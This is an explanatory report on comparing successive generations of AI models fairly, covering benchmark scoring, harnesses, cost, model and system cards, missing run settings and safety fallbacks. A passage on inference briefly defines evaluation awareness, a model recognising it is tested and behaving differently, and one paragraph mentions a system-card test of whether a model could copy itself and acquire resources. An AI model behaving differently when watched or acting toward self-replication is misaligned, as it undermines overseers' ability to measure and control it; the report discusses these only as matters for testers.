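# Documentation needed for fair comparison of successive AI models

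## What comparing two generations of a model involves

AI developers replace their models every few months and describe each new one as more capable, safer or cheaper than the one before. Comparing two generations of a model means checking that description against evidence, mostly scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A generation is any model that a developer releases as the successor to an earlier one, including point releases such as 5.1 after 5. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, for example, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, 3.6 Flash in July, 3.7 Flash in August and 3.8 Flash at the start of September.

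Two scores on the same benchmark can come from tests with different software, spending limits and grading methods. A gap between the scores may therefore reflect both the models and these differences in testing, and readers can separate the two only if the testers documented what they did.

### How a benchmark score comes about

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each, is a simple example. The tester first puts each question in a prompt that tells the model to answer and in what form. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, looked at four popular software libraries for this test and found that the prompt was worded differently in each.

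The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and the defaults in those four libraries ranged from 0 to 1. Many recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before answering. The tester cannot remove all randomness. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent testers from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. On a test this simple, wording and temperature may not matter much. When Epoch AI varied both for one open model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance could explain that spread.

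The tester then marks the answers. For multiple choice, a short program searches the answer for the chosen letter, and a strict program gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong format. Epoch AI recorded 15% on GPQA-Diamond for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Coding benchmarks usually run the model's code against a set of software tests. When answers are too open-ended for either method, a second model judges them. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the standard model-based scorer has the model under test mark its own answers unless the tester names another judge. Under that default, different judges would mark the old and new models, so comparing their scores could mislead.

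Last, the tester averages the marks. A model may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so careful testers run several trials of each task. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond. The score depends on how the tester combines the trials. The usual figure, pass@1, is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the stricter pass^k only if all of them do. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p* each time, independently, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three attempts, the same model scores about 98% on pass@3 and about 42% on pass^3.

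Agent tests, in which the model takes actions over many turns, add more moving parts. One example in the Inspect tutorial gives the model a Linux computer in a sealed environment and asks it to find a hidden string of text. The model reasons, runs a command, reads the result and goes round again. It may submit three answers and exchange at most 30 messages, and the scorer checks whether the string appears in the submission. The software that supplies the prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules is the harness, which many writers call a scaffold. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of an agent is a test of harness and model together. If someone raises the limit from 30 messages to 60, the score may go up with no change in the model at all. (Switching harnesses moved GPT-5's result on one coding benchmark by up to 11%, according to Epoch AI.)

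A benchmark result is a fact about particular items, say 430 correct answers out of 500. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, points out that hardly anyone cares about those items. People read the number as a measure of some general ability, then deploy a model or certify it as safe on that basis. Contamination and evaluation awareness can undermine this inference, and their effects can differ between generations. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data, and an old benchmark has usually had more chances to enter a newer model's data. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

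### What "better" can mean

"Is the new model better?" can mean whether the model itself improved, whether the best attainable performance rose, or whether a user now gets more for the same money, and each of these questions needs its own test.

To learn whether the model itself improved, a tester changes only the model and keeps the tasks, marking, harness, tools and limits on time and tokens the same. The tester runs one identifiable snapshot of each model, because a developer can change what runs under a product name. Epoch AI recommends a simple standard harness for this purpose. Such comparisons used to be scarce. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) searched earlier work for results from nine models on nine agent benchmarks, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of the models in the same harness.

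A shared harness still does not guarantee a fair comparison, because it may happen to suit one model's behavior. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post by the software vendor Arize, gives an example. An Anthropic engineer named Buleandra saw a newer model make what looked like a real gain, large enough to report to the company's researchers. The transcripts showed that the new model tended to cap the number of rows its database queries returned, which let it avoid a fault in the harness. Once Buleandra fixed the fault, much of the gain disappeared.

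To learn whether the best attainable performance rose, the tester lets each model use the harness, prompts and settings that suit it best, but keeps the tasks and marking fixed. NAAIMES likewise holds that marking should always be equal, while the conditions under which a model produces its answers depend on what the tester wants to know, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, is the weak point of this comparison. If a developer spends six weeks tuning the harness for a new model and reuses last year's figure for the old one, the difference in scores partly reflects the extra tuning. Tuning can also fit the test too closely, so the network's guide suggests, as a rule of thumb, that testers tune on 70–80% of the tasks and take the final score from the rest, which they have never looked at.

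To answer a user's question about money, the tester fixes spending per task and lets everything else vary. *ParetoSaddler* (2026), a paper on tuning harnesses automatically, frames this as maximizing quality within a cost budget. Accounting for cost can change the ranking of models considerably. In the tests by Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 30% on a set of scientific data tasks, and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Token prices alone are not enough to compare costs, because models and harnesses differ in how many tokens they use. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) plots 21 pairings of harness and model by success and total cost. Only three lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other pairing is at least as good on both measures and better on one. All three use the same model in different harnesses. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026)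 concludes that harness design can change cost a lot with very little effect on accuracy.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A benchmark has 200 coding tasks, and every attempt uses its full token allowance. The old model costs $4 per million tokens and the new one $8. In a plain harness shared by both models, with 100,000 tokens per task, the old model solves 104 tasks and the new one 120. Over the past year, engineers have built a harness around the old model's quirks. With that harness and 125,000 tokens per task, the old model solves 140. The new model also solves 140 in the best harness anyone has found for it so far, using 150,000 tokens per task.

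Suppose a customer has 50 cents to spend on each task. That buys exactly 125,000 tokens of the old model, enough for its best result. It buys only 62,500 tokens of the new model, which solves at most 116 tasks with that many.

| Question | What stays fixed | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model itself improve? | Tasks, marking, harness, 100,000 tokens per task | 52% | 60% |
| Did the best attainable performance rise? | Tasks and marking | 70% | 70% |
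| Does the user get more for the same money? | Tasks, marking, $0.50 per task | 70% | 58% |

So the model improved, the ceiling has not changed, and this customer would be worse off upgrading. The ceiling may still rise as engineers learn how to work with the new model. All the percentages in the table are correct, but comparing the old model's 52% with the new model's 70% is misleading, because the resulting 18-point gain doesn't answer any of the questions.

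### Who relies on the answers

Developers compare generations to judge how dangerous a new model might be. Anthropic sets capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. In its October 2026 model report, the company reasons that Claude Haiku 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds for biological and chemical weapons or for autonomy, because it is less capable than the company's most advanced models and, on most tests, less capable than the earlier Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The comparison also determined how much testing the model received. Because the model was not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests of its biological and chemical abilities and skipped the trials with human experts. These comparisons need to reflect a model's best attainable performance, since a poorly elicited model can score below a threshold it ought to cross.

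Governments both test models and use test results to decide what to buy. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST expects evaluation reports to inform procurement decisions and names procurement specialists among their readers. Some government tests are too sensitive to show developers. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a pilot in which the outside evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts, an arrangement that also guards against contamination.

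Forecasters need a series of scores rather than a pair. According to Anthropic's guide to agent testing, models went from 40% to over 80% in a year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Anyone extrapolating that trend should know how much of the rise came from better harnesses, which may not keep improving at the same rate. Once most models score near the top, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates them, and forecasters move to a harder one. To join the two series, they need a bridge model, which is a model tested on both benchmarks.

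Buyers mostly want to know whether to switch, and public scores often don't help them decide. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the gaps between their headline scores were tiny, and Lambert, in *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models, considered them no help in choosing between the two. People found the differences by working with the models. Companies can run tests on their own tasks, but the announcement for Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an online session for product builders, says that most teams selling agents cannot tell whether a new model improves their product. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells the new models, but the claim is believable because so many parts of an agent can change a score.

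### Where the results appear

Scores appear in several kinds of document. A research paper describes a method and its results, ideally in enough detail for others to repeat the work. A technical report is a developer's long account of how it built and tested a model. A model card is shorter and more structured, and covers a model's properties, intended uses and test results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) card makes comparison easier by including a column for the model's predecessor. But cards can change after publication. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that the company may update its evaluations from time to time.

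A system card is a longer release document that covers the model, its safeguards, safety tests and the decision to deploy it. Many of its findings are relative to other models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic rates the model's resistance to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. A launch post is the public announcement, usually with a table of selected scores. Anthropic included such a table when it announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and set the price at less than half that of Claude Mythos Preview.

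A model page is a model's standing entry on its developer's site or on a download site. One such page, *Gemma 4 31B*, gives scores on a mathematics competition of 89.2% for Google's new open model and 20.8% for the older Gemma 3 27B, which is listed under the heading "no think". The older model answered without a reasoning stage, so the gap reflects both a change of model and a change in how the model works through a problem. An evaluation-method page explains how the developer got its numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) lists the exact model identifier, the number of attempts and the harness for some of the agent tests. It also explains that the figures for rival models come from the rivals' own reports unless the page names another source. For many of the benchmarks, that source is a public leaderboard or a test that Google ran itself. Developers use these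 labels loosely, and Anthropic files its system cards under the heading "Model cards" on one of its sites.

Who ran the test matters more than the label. Results from the model's developer are first-party results, and those from someone independent of the developer are third-party results. The two can differ widely. For the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take three points. Epoch AI suspected a difference in settings but could not identify it, because testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

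## From research papers to system cards, launch posts and model pages

In 2020, a reader could learn how a developer had built and tested a leading language model by reading one research paper. By 2026, that could require reading a launch post, a system card, a page on test methods and the cards of several earlier models. The newer documents include far more information about safety and behavior, but usually much less about training.

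### The first model cards

Model cards began as a form for small, specialized models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted online in 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. Their template has nine parts, including intended uses, test data and results for different groups of people. One of their two worked examples covers two versions of a program that detects toxic comments. Both versions were tested on the same template sentences, with words for different identities swapped in, so readers could see for which groups the newer version had improved. The paper therefore included a fair comparison of two generations, though this was easy because the program had a single task.

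Google has since argued, in its own account of the format, that no single layout works for every model and that the structure should stay flexible. That is reasonable for a company that documents both face detectors and chatbots, but it makes two cards harder to compare, since neither has to contain what the other does.

At first, developers published research papers about their large language models. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a 75-page paper by Brown, Mann and colleagues. They reported scores for eight model sizes, explained how many worked examples each prompt contained, and checked the benchmarks for overlap with the training data. They also admitted that a bug had left some of that overlap in place and that retraining would have cost too much. The paper left out some details, identifying two of the training sources only as Books1 and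 Books2, but anyone comparing GPT-3 with a later model at least knew roughly what had gone into GPT-3.

### GPT-4 and the first system cards

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it declined to give details of how it had built the model, citing competition and safety.

| Item | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 technical report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
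| Architecture | Layers and dimensions of eight model sizes | Only the general type, a Transformer |
| Training data | Five sources, with sizes and proportions | "Publicly available" and licensed data, no list |
| Computing used | About 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training method | Token counts, batch sizes, learning rates | General stages only, no settings |
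| Overlap of tests with training data | Reported | Reported |
| Safety | One section on misuse, bias and energy use | A system card of about 60 pages |

How much this limits a comparison depends on the question. OpenAI gave scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same exams and described in an appendix how it had prompted and marked them, so readers could still judge whether the new model did better. But it gave forecasters no way to estimate how much of the gain came from a bigger model, more data or better training.

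In exchange, readers got a system card, as the bottom row of the table shows. System cards were about a year old at the time. Meta had published a pilot card in February 2022 for the system that ranks Instagram's feed, and OpenAI used the name that April for a document on the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2. The GPT-3 paper had nothing comparable to the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described how more than 50 outside experts had probed the model for dangerous behavior, printed answers from an early version next to answers from the launch version, and reported a test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own.

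Anthropic's documentation changed in the same way. The company called its 2023 and 2024 documents model cards, then switched to "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The Claude 4 system card, published that May, was about 120 pages long.

### Late and missing documents in 2025

By 2025, some developers were releasing models before their documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card on April 16. Google considered the first release experimental, but people had been using the model for three weeks when the card came out. A full technical report followed in June. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a short model card in late August.

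The technical report on Gemini 2.5 was useful, though readers had to wait for it. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, a smaller model in the same family, still named the architecture, a "mixture of experts" that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and referred readers to a section of the report for more. Meta described Llama 3 in a long paper in July 2024, but when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it published a launch post and a model card without a technical report.

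Llama 4 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can therefore rerun the tests, which partly makes up for the missing documentation. But the downloaded files do not show what the training data was or how Meta got its own scores.

Other open-weight developers stayed closer to the older practice, at least through the end of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model in December 2024 that gave the architecture, the number of training tokens and the computing time. Its peer-reviewed paper on the R1 model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and it published another technical report, on V3.2, that December. Alibaba and Moonshot AI also wrote reports on their main models of 2025. These papers also share the GPT-3 paper's weaknesses. The V3 report, for instance, has a lot on engineering and very little on safety.

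### Release documents in 2026

Laws in California and the European Union now require some documentation, but companies still present it in very different forms. Google tends to publish short model cards and put other details on separate pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a card from September, contains benchmark and safety results. Google refers readers to a separate page for the test methods and to the 3.7 Flash card for the architecture, training data and hardware.

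That reference is the first of several. A reader looking for the architecture has to go to Google DeepMind's August card for 3.7 Flash, then to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, and finally the November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro. When Google DeepMind introduced that last card, it said the card contained more essential information than its predecessors. Each reference is sensible on its own, since Google says it based each of the three latest Flash models on the one before. But after opening six cards, the reader still doesn't learn what changed in training between one Flash model and the next.

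The safety results for 3.8 Flash are also hard to connect to anything older. Google DeepMind reports most of them as changes from 3.7 Flash, such as a rise of 5.4 percentage points on a multilingual safety test where lower is better. It warns that it has improved the tests, so that the figures are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Adding up the changes from card to card therefore won't show how far the models have moved over a year. (For one row, on tone, a footnote gives the baseline as Gemini 3 Flash, while the column heading gives it as 3.7 Flash.)

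Anthropic, by contrast, puts nearly everything into one very long system card. xAI was the last large American developer to start publishing extensive documentation. Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to have any, according to *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026). Free Systems' card site, which belongs to the same project, dates the model to August 2026.

Campsie, Hall and wisdom, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, wanted to see whether the useful parts of a system card would fit on a trading card. They collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. The model cards must be a good deal shorter, since 22 documents of that length would total about 675,000 words. Anthropic's documents were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, is listed on the card site at roughly 28,000 words,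 which is below the system card average.

Word counts don't measure how much of the text helps with a comparison. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards contain dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful, and that developers who report the same benchmark may use different subsets of tasks or different reasoning effort. The collection, which has since grown to 28 models, also leans toward two companies, with nine models from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic. OpenAI's nine date from April 2025 to September 2026, so someone following only that company had a new set of documents to read about every two months.

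On balance, comparing the safety of two recent models is much easier than it was in 2020, but explaining a difference in capability is harder, except with some open-weight models. Developers may well have published whether two scores came from the same kind of test, but readers have to find the right page.

### Which benchmarks developers put in launch posts

Launch posts are the most visible of these documents, and developers choose which benchmarks to include in them. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) manually recorded every benchmark in the main announcements of 139 releases from 11 developers in 2025. They found at least one benchmark in 112 of the announcements.

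The announcements used 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for high-school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%.

These numbers are a bigger problem for comparing rival developers' models than for comparing successive models from one developer. Of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used, 57 appeared in two or more releases and the rest in only one. The 57 can't help anyone choose between Google and OpenAI, but they may help compare a model with its successor. Even a benchmark that appears once can support one comparison if the developer printed the old model's score next to the new one, but it can't support a series of three or four models.

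The announcements are probably less comparable than the counts imply, because Baack and colleagues merged most variants of a benchmark under one name. When a developer cited LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that its makers keep updating, without naming the edition, they inferred it from the model's release date and the footnotes. Two announcements can therefore share a benchmark in this dataset but report scores on different questions. Developers also disagreed about what LiveCodeBench measures. Only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a test of coding, while others listed it under reasoning or agent skills.

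The design has limits too. It covers only one year, so a benchmark released in fall 2025 had little chance to appear twice, and about 28% of the benchmarks date from that year. It also leaves out model cards, where developers may well have repeated the previous year's tests without advertising them. This omission matters most for safety, because none of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements tested for bias, harm or resistance to attack, and Baack and colleagues note that developers usually report such results in the cards.

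They conclude that developers use these benchmarks mainly to tell a story of progress. There is some evidence for this, since developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and more than half of those 36 were new in 2025. But fragmentation also has an innocent cause. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers often write new tests because the old ones are saturated or no longer capture what they want to measure. The counts alone can't show which motive led developers to create their own benchmarks.

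### Missing settings in public databases

Even a shared benchmark is of limited use if nobody recorded how the test was run. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) proposed a reporting format in *Evaluation Cards*. In June 2026, they applied it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks to measure how often this information is missing.

They sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each included the minimum information a stranger would need to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, they required only the temperature and the maximum output length. For agent tests, they also required the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. At least one item was missing in 96.5% of the combinations, and the plan and limits were missing for every agent test. The database held both developer and independent results for 180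 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the independent testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained 0.0%.

A setting that is blank in a database may have been published in a document that nobody copied into the database, so the blank does not prove that the tester kept the setting secret. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe the public repository that supplied the run data in *Every Eval Ever*, and their account largely supports this caution. They deliberately accept incomplete records, since a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. Much of the material comes from leaderboards, whose operators tend to publish scores without settings.

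Reuel and colleagues give the example of a record for GPT-4o from the leaderboard of HELM, a testing project at Stanford. The record shows no temperature or output limit, and it lists the version of the testing software as unknown. HELM also releases detailed files on its runs, and the conversion program that Batzner and colleagues wrote for those files extracts both the temperature and the output limit. The database lacks these two settings, even though HELM published them, because the record came from the leaderboard's summary.

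The figure of exactly zero for developers looks suspicious for the same reason. Scores can enter the repository through LLM Stats, a service that gathers scores for many models and benchmarks. The program that converts its data copies scores, links, prices and information about who ran the test, but not run settings. If many of the developers' scores came in this way, their settings would be missing from the repository even if the companies had published them.

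Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports that its scores are pass@1, that it used the default sampling settings unless it indicates otherwise, and that it averaged several trials on the smaller benchmarks. These details are useful, but the document doesn't give values for the default settings, so a reader has to look up what they were at the time. A strict auditor working from the original document might still record the temperature as missing.

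The 96.5% is the share of database records that don't contain enough information to repeat a test. The share of tests whose settings the testers never published is lower, and estimating it would require checking a sample of the blanks against the original documents. Some of those blanks would probably remain, as Epoch AI's unexplained disagreement with Anthropic on GPQA-Diamond suggests. The measure is also lenient in that a record can pass without the wording of the prompt.

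The same problem affects a second result of the audit even more. Reuel and colleagues scored each benchmark's documentation on 28 fields and got a median of 10.7%. They took most of the information for these scores from automatically generated descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% and the others 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects which benchmarks had a generated description.

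The audit also found that 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. This figure, too, depends on what the database contains. About 27,000 of its results come from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which tested thousands of open models on the same six benchmarks for its leaderboard. Few people would ever repeat most of those runs. Prominent models and popular benchmarks have results from more sources. Nineteen organizations had reported results for GPT-5, and 41.4% of the models tested on MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning, had scores from at least two organizations. Errors in matching names also raise the 98.2% figure. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software identified 77.4% correctly. When it files one benchmark under two names, two organizations' results for the same model can be counted as two pairs with one source each.

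When several organizations did report the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). For GPT-5 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, three organizations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, a wider gap than many developers claim between successive generations. Not all of these disagreements are real. The audit lists two MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, but Meta released four sizes of Llama 3.2, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the two organizations may have tested different ones.

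## Recording which model was tested and how the benchmark was run

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable is available to anyone and has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organizations. Anthropic ran both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard engineering and science tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.

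| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Final | Final |
| Reasoning effort | Max | Max |
| Sampling settings | Default | Default |
| Safeguards | Extra blocks in biology and cybersecurity | Looser |
| Benchmark | Version 4.0, 66 tasks | Version 4.0, 66 tasks |
| Harness | Claude Code, "bare" mode | Claude Code, "bare" mode |
| Trials per task, averaged | 15 | 10 |
| Score | 55.8% | 60.9% |

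A record with only "Claude 5.1" and the benchmark's name would fit the score of either Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. Each score has a standard error of up to 2 points, so chance could explain part of the gap between them. But Anthropic found a gap in the same direction a generation earlier, when Fable 5 scored 42% and Mythos 5 scored 45%. Mixing up the names would also distort comparisons between generations. Fable improved by 14 points from 5 to 5.1, but comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5.1 would show a gain of 19 points.

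### Snapshot and reasoning effort

Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and these can behave differently. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for some tests. The scores in its system card come from the final snapshots unless the card notes otherwise. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, follows the same rule and labels an exception, an experiment in which an earlier version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours speeding up its own software. Without such labels, readers can't tell whether a score belongs to the model on sale.

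If a record contains only a product name, or an alias that the developer can point to a newer snapshot, someone who repeats the test three months later may unknowingly test a different model. Recording the full identifier prevents this, but the tester should also record the date, because the software around a fixed snapshot can change. For example, Anthropic revised the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it changed a safeguard so that flagged requests about developing AI models now go to one of its Opus models.

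Reasoning effort can determine which of two model generations scores higher. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, has 150 coding tasks and penalizes code that a project's maintainers would not accept. Fable 5.1 scored slightly above Fable 5 at low and medium effort, but below it at high effort and beyond. Anthropic explains that at higher effort the newer model occasionally made small changes in files outside the task, which the benchmark counts as a failure even if the changes are useful. Fable 5.1's best score was therefore 63.6% at medium effort, against 64.9% for Fable 5 at "xhigh". A table with just those two numbers would suggest a small decline, though a customer who always uses medium effort would get a slightly better model for about half the price.

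Comparing effort levels across developers is harder still. In SpaceXAI's published results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, Grok 4.6 solved 26.0% of tasks at "high" effort, while Claude Opus 5 solved 43.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 34.6% and Fable 5 34.1%, all at "max". Grok 4.6 has a higher setting, xhigh, which SpaceXAI didn't report for this benchmark. On the four benchmarks with results for both levels, xhigh added between 0.6 and 7 points. Even a gain of 7 points would leave Grok 4.6 in last place, so the mismatch probably didn't change the order, but it may well have widened the gaps in scores.

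The labels have no common scale, so one company's "high" may involve more reasoning than another's "max". A record should therefore include how many tokens the model used or what each task cost. SpaceXAI reports token use for a benchmark from the coding-software company Cursor, on which Grok 4.6 averaged 41,136 output tokens per task at xhigh.

Within the Grok family, the comparison with the previous model is fairer. Grok 4.5 solved 15.7% of the Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks, also at high effort, its highest setting. But *Presentamos Grok 4.7*, Cursor's announcement of a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, compares Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high in most rows. On EEBench, a test of circuit design, the scores are 64.0% and 53.0%, an apparent gain of 11 points. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 also reports a score of 60.0% at xhigh, so the gain at equal effort is 4 points. Readers can make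 this correction only because both companies labeled the settings.

People can also introduce errors when they copy labels. Anthropic lists Fable 5's 64.9% on FrontierCode as an xhigh result, but SpaceXAI lists the same figure as a max result. Unless both levels produced the same score, one of the labels is wrong.

### Sampling settings and serving provider

Temperature is the best-known sampling setting. Others, such as top-p and top-k, limit which tokens the model may pick from. If a report omits these settings, nobody can repeat the run exactly, but the effect on the score may be small. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that GPQA-Diamond scores for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, ranged from 74% to 80% at high reasoning effort. Repeated runs with nothing changed varied about as much as runs with different prompts and temperatures.

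This result is reassuring for multiple-choice tests, but it covers only one reasoning model and a small set of questions, so a real effect of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Epoch AI adds that prompts mattered more for earlier models and still matter a great deal in agent tests. So in a comparison across several years, the older model's score may depend on the prompt much more than the newer model's score.

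Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from an independent testing company, lists the temperature as "Default" in the settings panel and as 1.0 in the notes. With the number, readers can still tell which temperature was used if Anthropic later changes the default.

The serving provider is the company whose computers run the model. An open-weight model may have a dozen providers, and Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in results. It ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, sending some of the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers. It kept everything else the same and averaged four runs, and every model's score still varied with the provider.

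| Fault | Where Epoch AI found it |
|---|---|
| Rejected requests because of rate limits | Several providers, especially with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
| Empty or cut-off answers, although the model had tokens left | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| A lower output limit than the provider advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| An output limit too low for the test | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras with gpt-oss 120B, which needs more than 32,000 tokens |
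| No answer within ten minutes | A few responses |
| Endless repetition until the output limit | Rare |
| Reasoning effort setting lost on the way | Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, with gpt-oss |

In the experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong. It normally clears up all errors before publishing scores on its benchmarking site, so the experiment overstates how much a careful tester's published scores would vary. Rate limits produce an error message, but a truncated answer can look like a wrong one. The lost effort setting is harder to notice, since the tester's files would show "high" while the model scored the same at all three levels. Some of these faults may have been fixed since 2025, which is another reason to record the provider and the date together.

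The faults also affect model generations unequally. Providers were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, then a recent release, than the more established Qwen3. Independent testers want to publish results as soon as a model comes out, when providers have had the least time to fix such faults. An early comparison of an open model with its predecessor can therefore underrate the new model.

Even with one provider, the format of the request can affect a model's score. Developers often accept requests in a common format that OpenAI introduced, as well as in a format of their own. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format, according to Epoch AI, and the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service. Using the common format for every model makes the tests look uniform, but may lower some models'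 scores.

### Fallback models and safeguards

Sometimes a model other than the one being tested answers a benchmark question. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests, and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer the requests they flagged. The company's early data showed no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions. But benchmarks contain more science and security questions than ordinary use does. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, recorded fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

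In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the switch happened automatically and appeared only in a separate log entry, so testers could easily miss it. Most testers used the API, which returned a refusal instead. They could then either have Opus 4.8 try the task or mark it as failed.

On GPQA-Diamond, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with the fallback, which ranked second, and at 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, where few tasks triggered a refusal, the choice of scoring method changed the score by only about 0.2 points.

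A third way to count is to score the model only on the tasks it handled without a fallback. SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping software services running. When Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on its 262 tasks, a fallback model assisted on 195. The score was 22.90% with fallback (60 tasks solved) and 10.69% without (28 tasks). Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. The 22.90% score is the relevant one for customers who turn on the fallback, and the 10.69% score for those who don't. The 42% comes closest to the model's own ability, but the classifiers selected those 67 tasks, which may be easier than the rest.

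Fallback can also make a new generation look better than it is. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, scored 80.52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Fable 5.1, with both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as fallbacks, scored 85.02%. Tasks on which a fallback model assisted contributed 6 points to the newer score. Opus 5 is much stronger than Opus 4.8 at this sort of work, so some of the 4.5-point gain may come from Opus 5. Vals AI gives Fable 5.1 a score of 79.03% when assisted tasks are counted as failures. A fair comparison would use a Fable 5 score calculated the same way.

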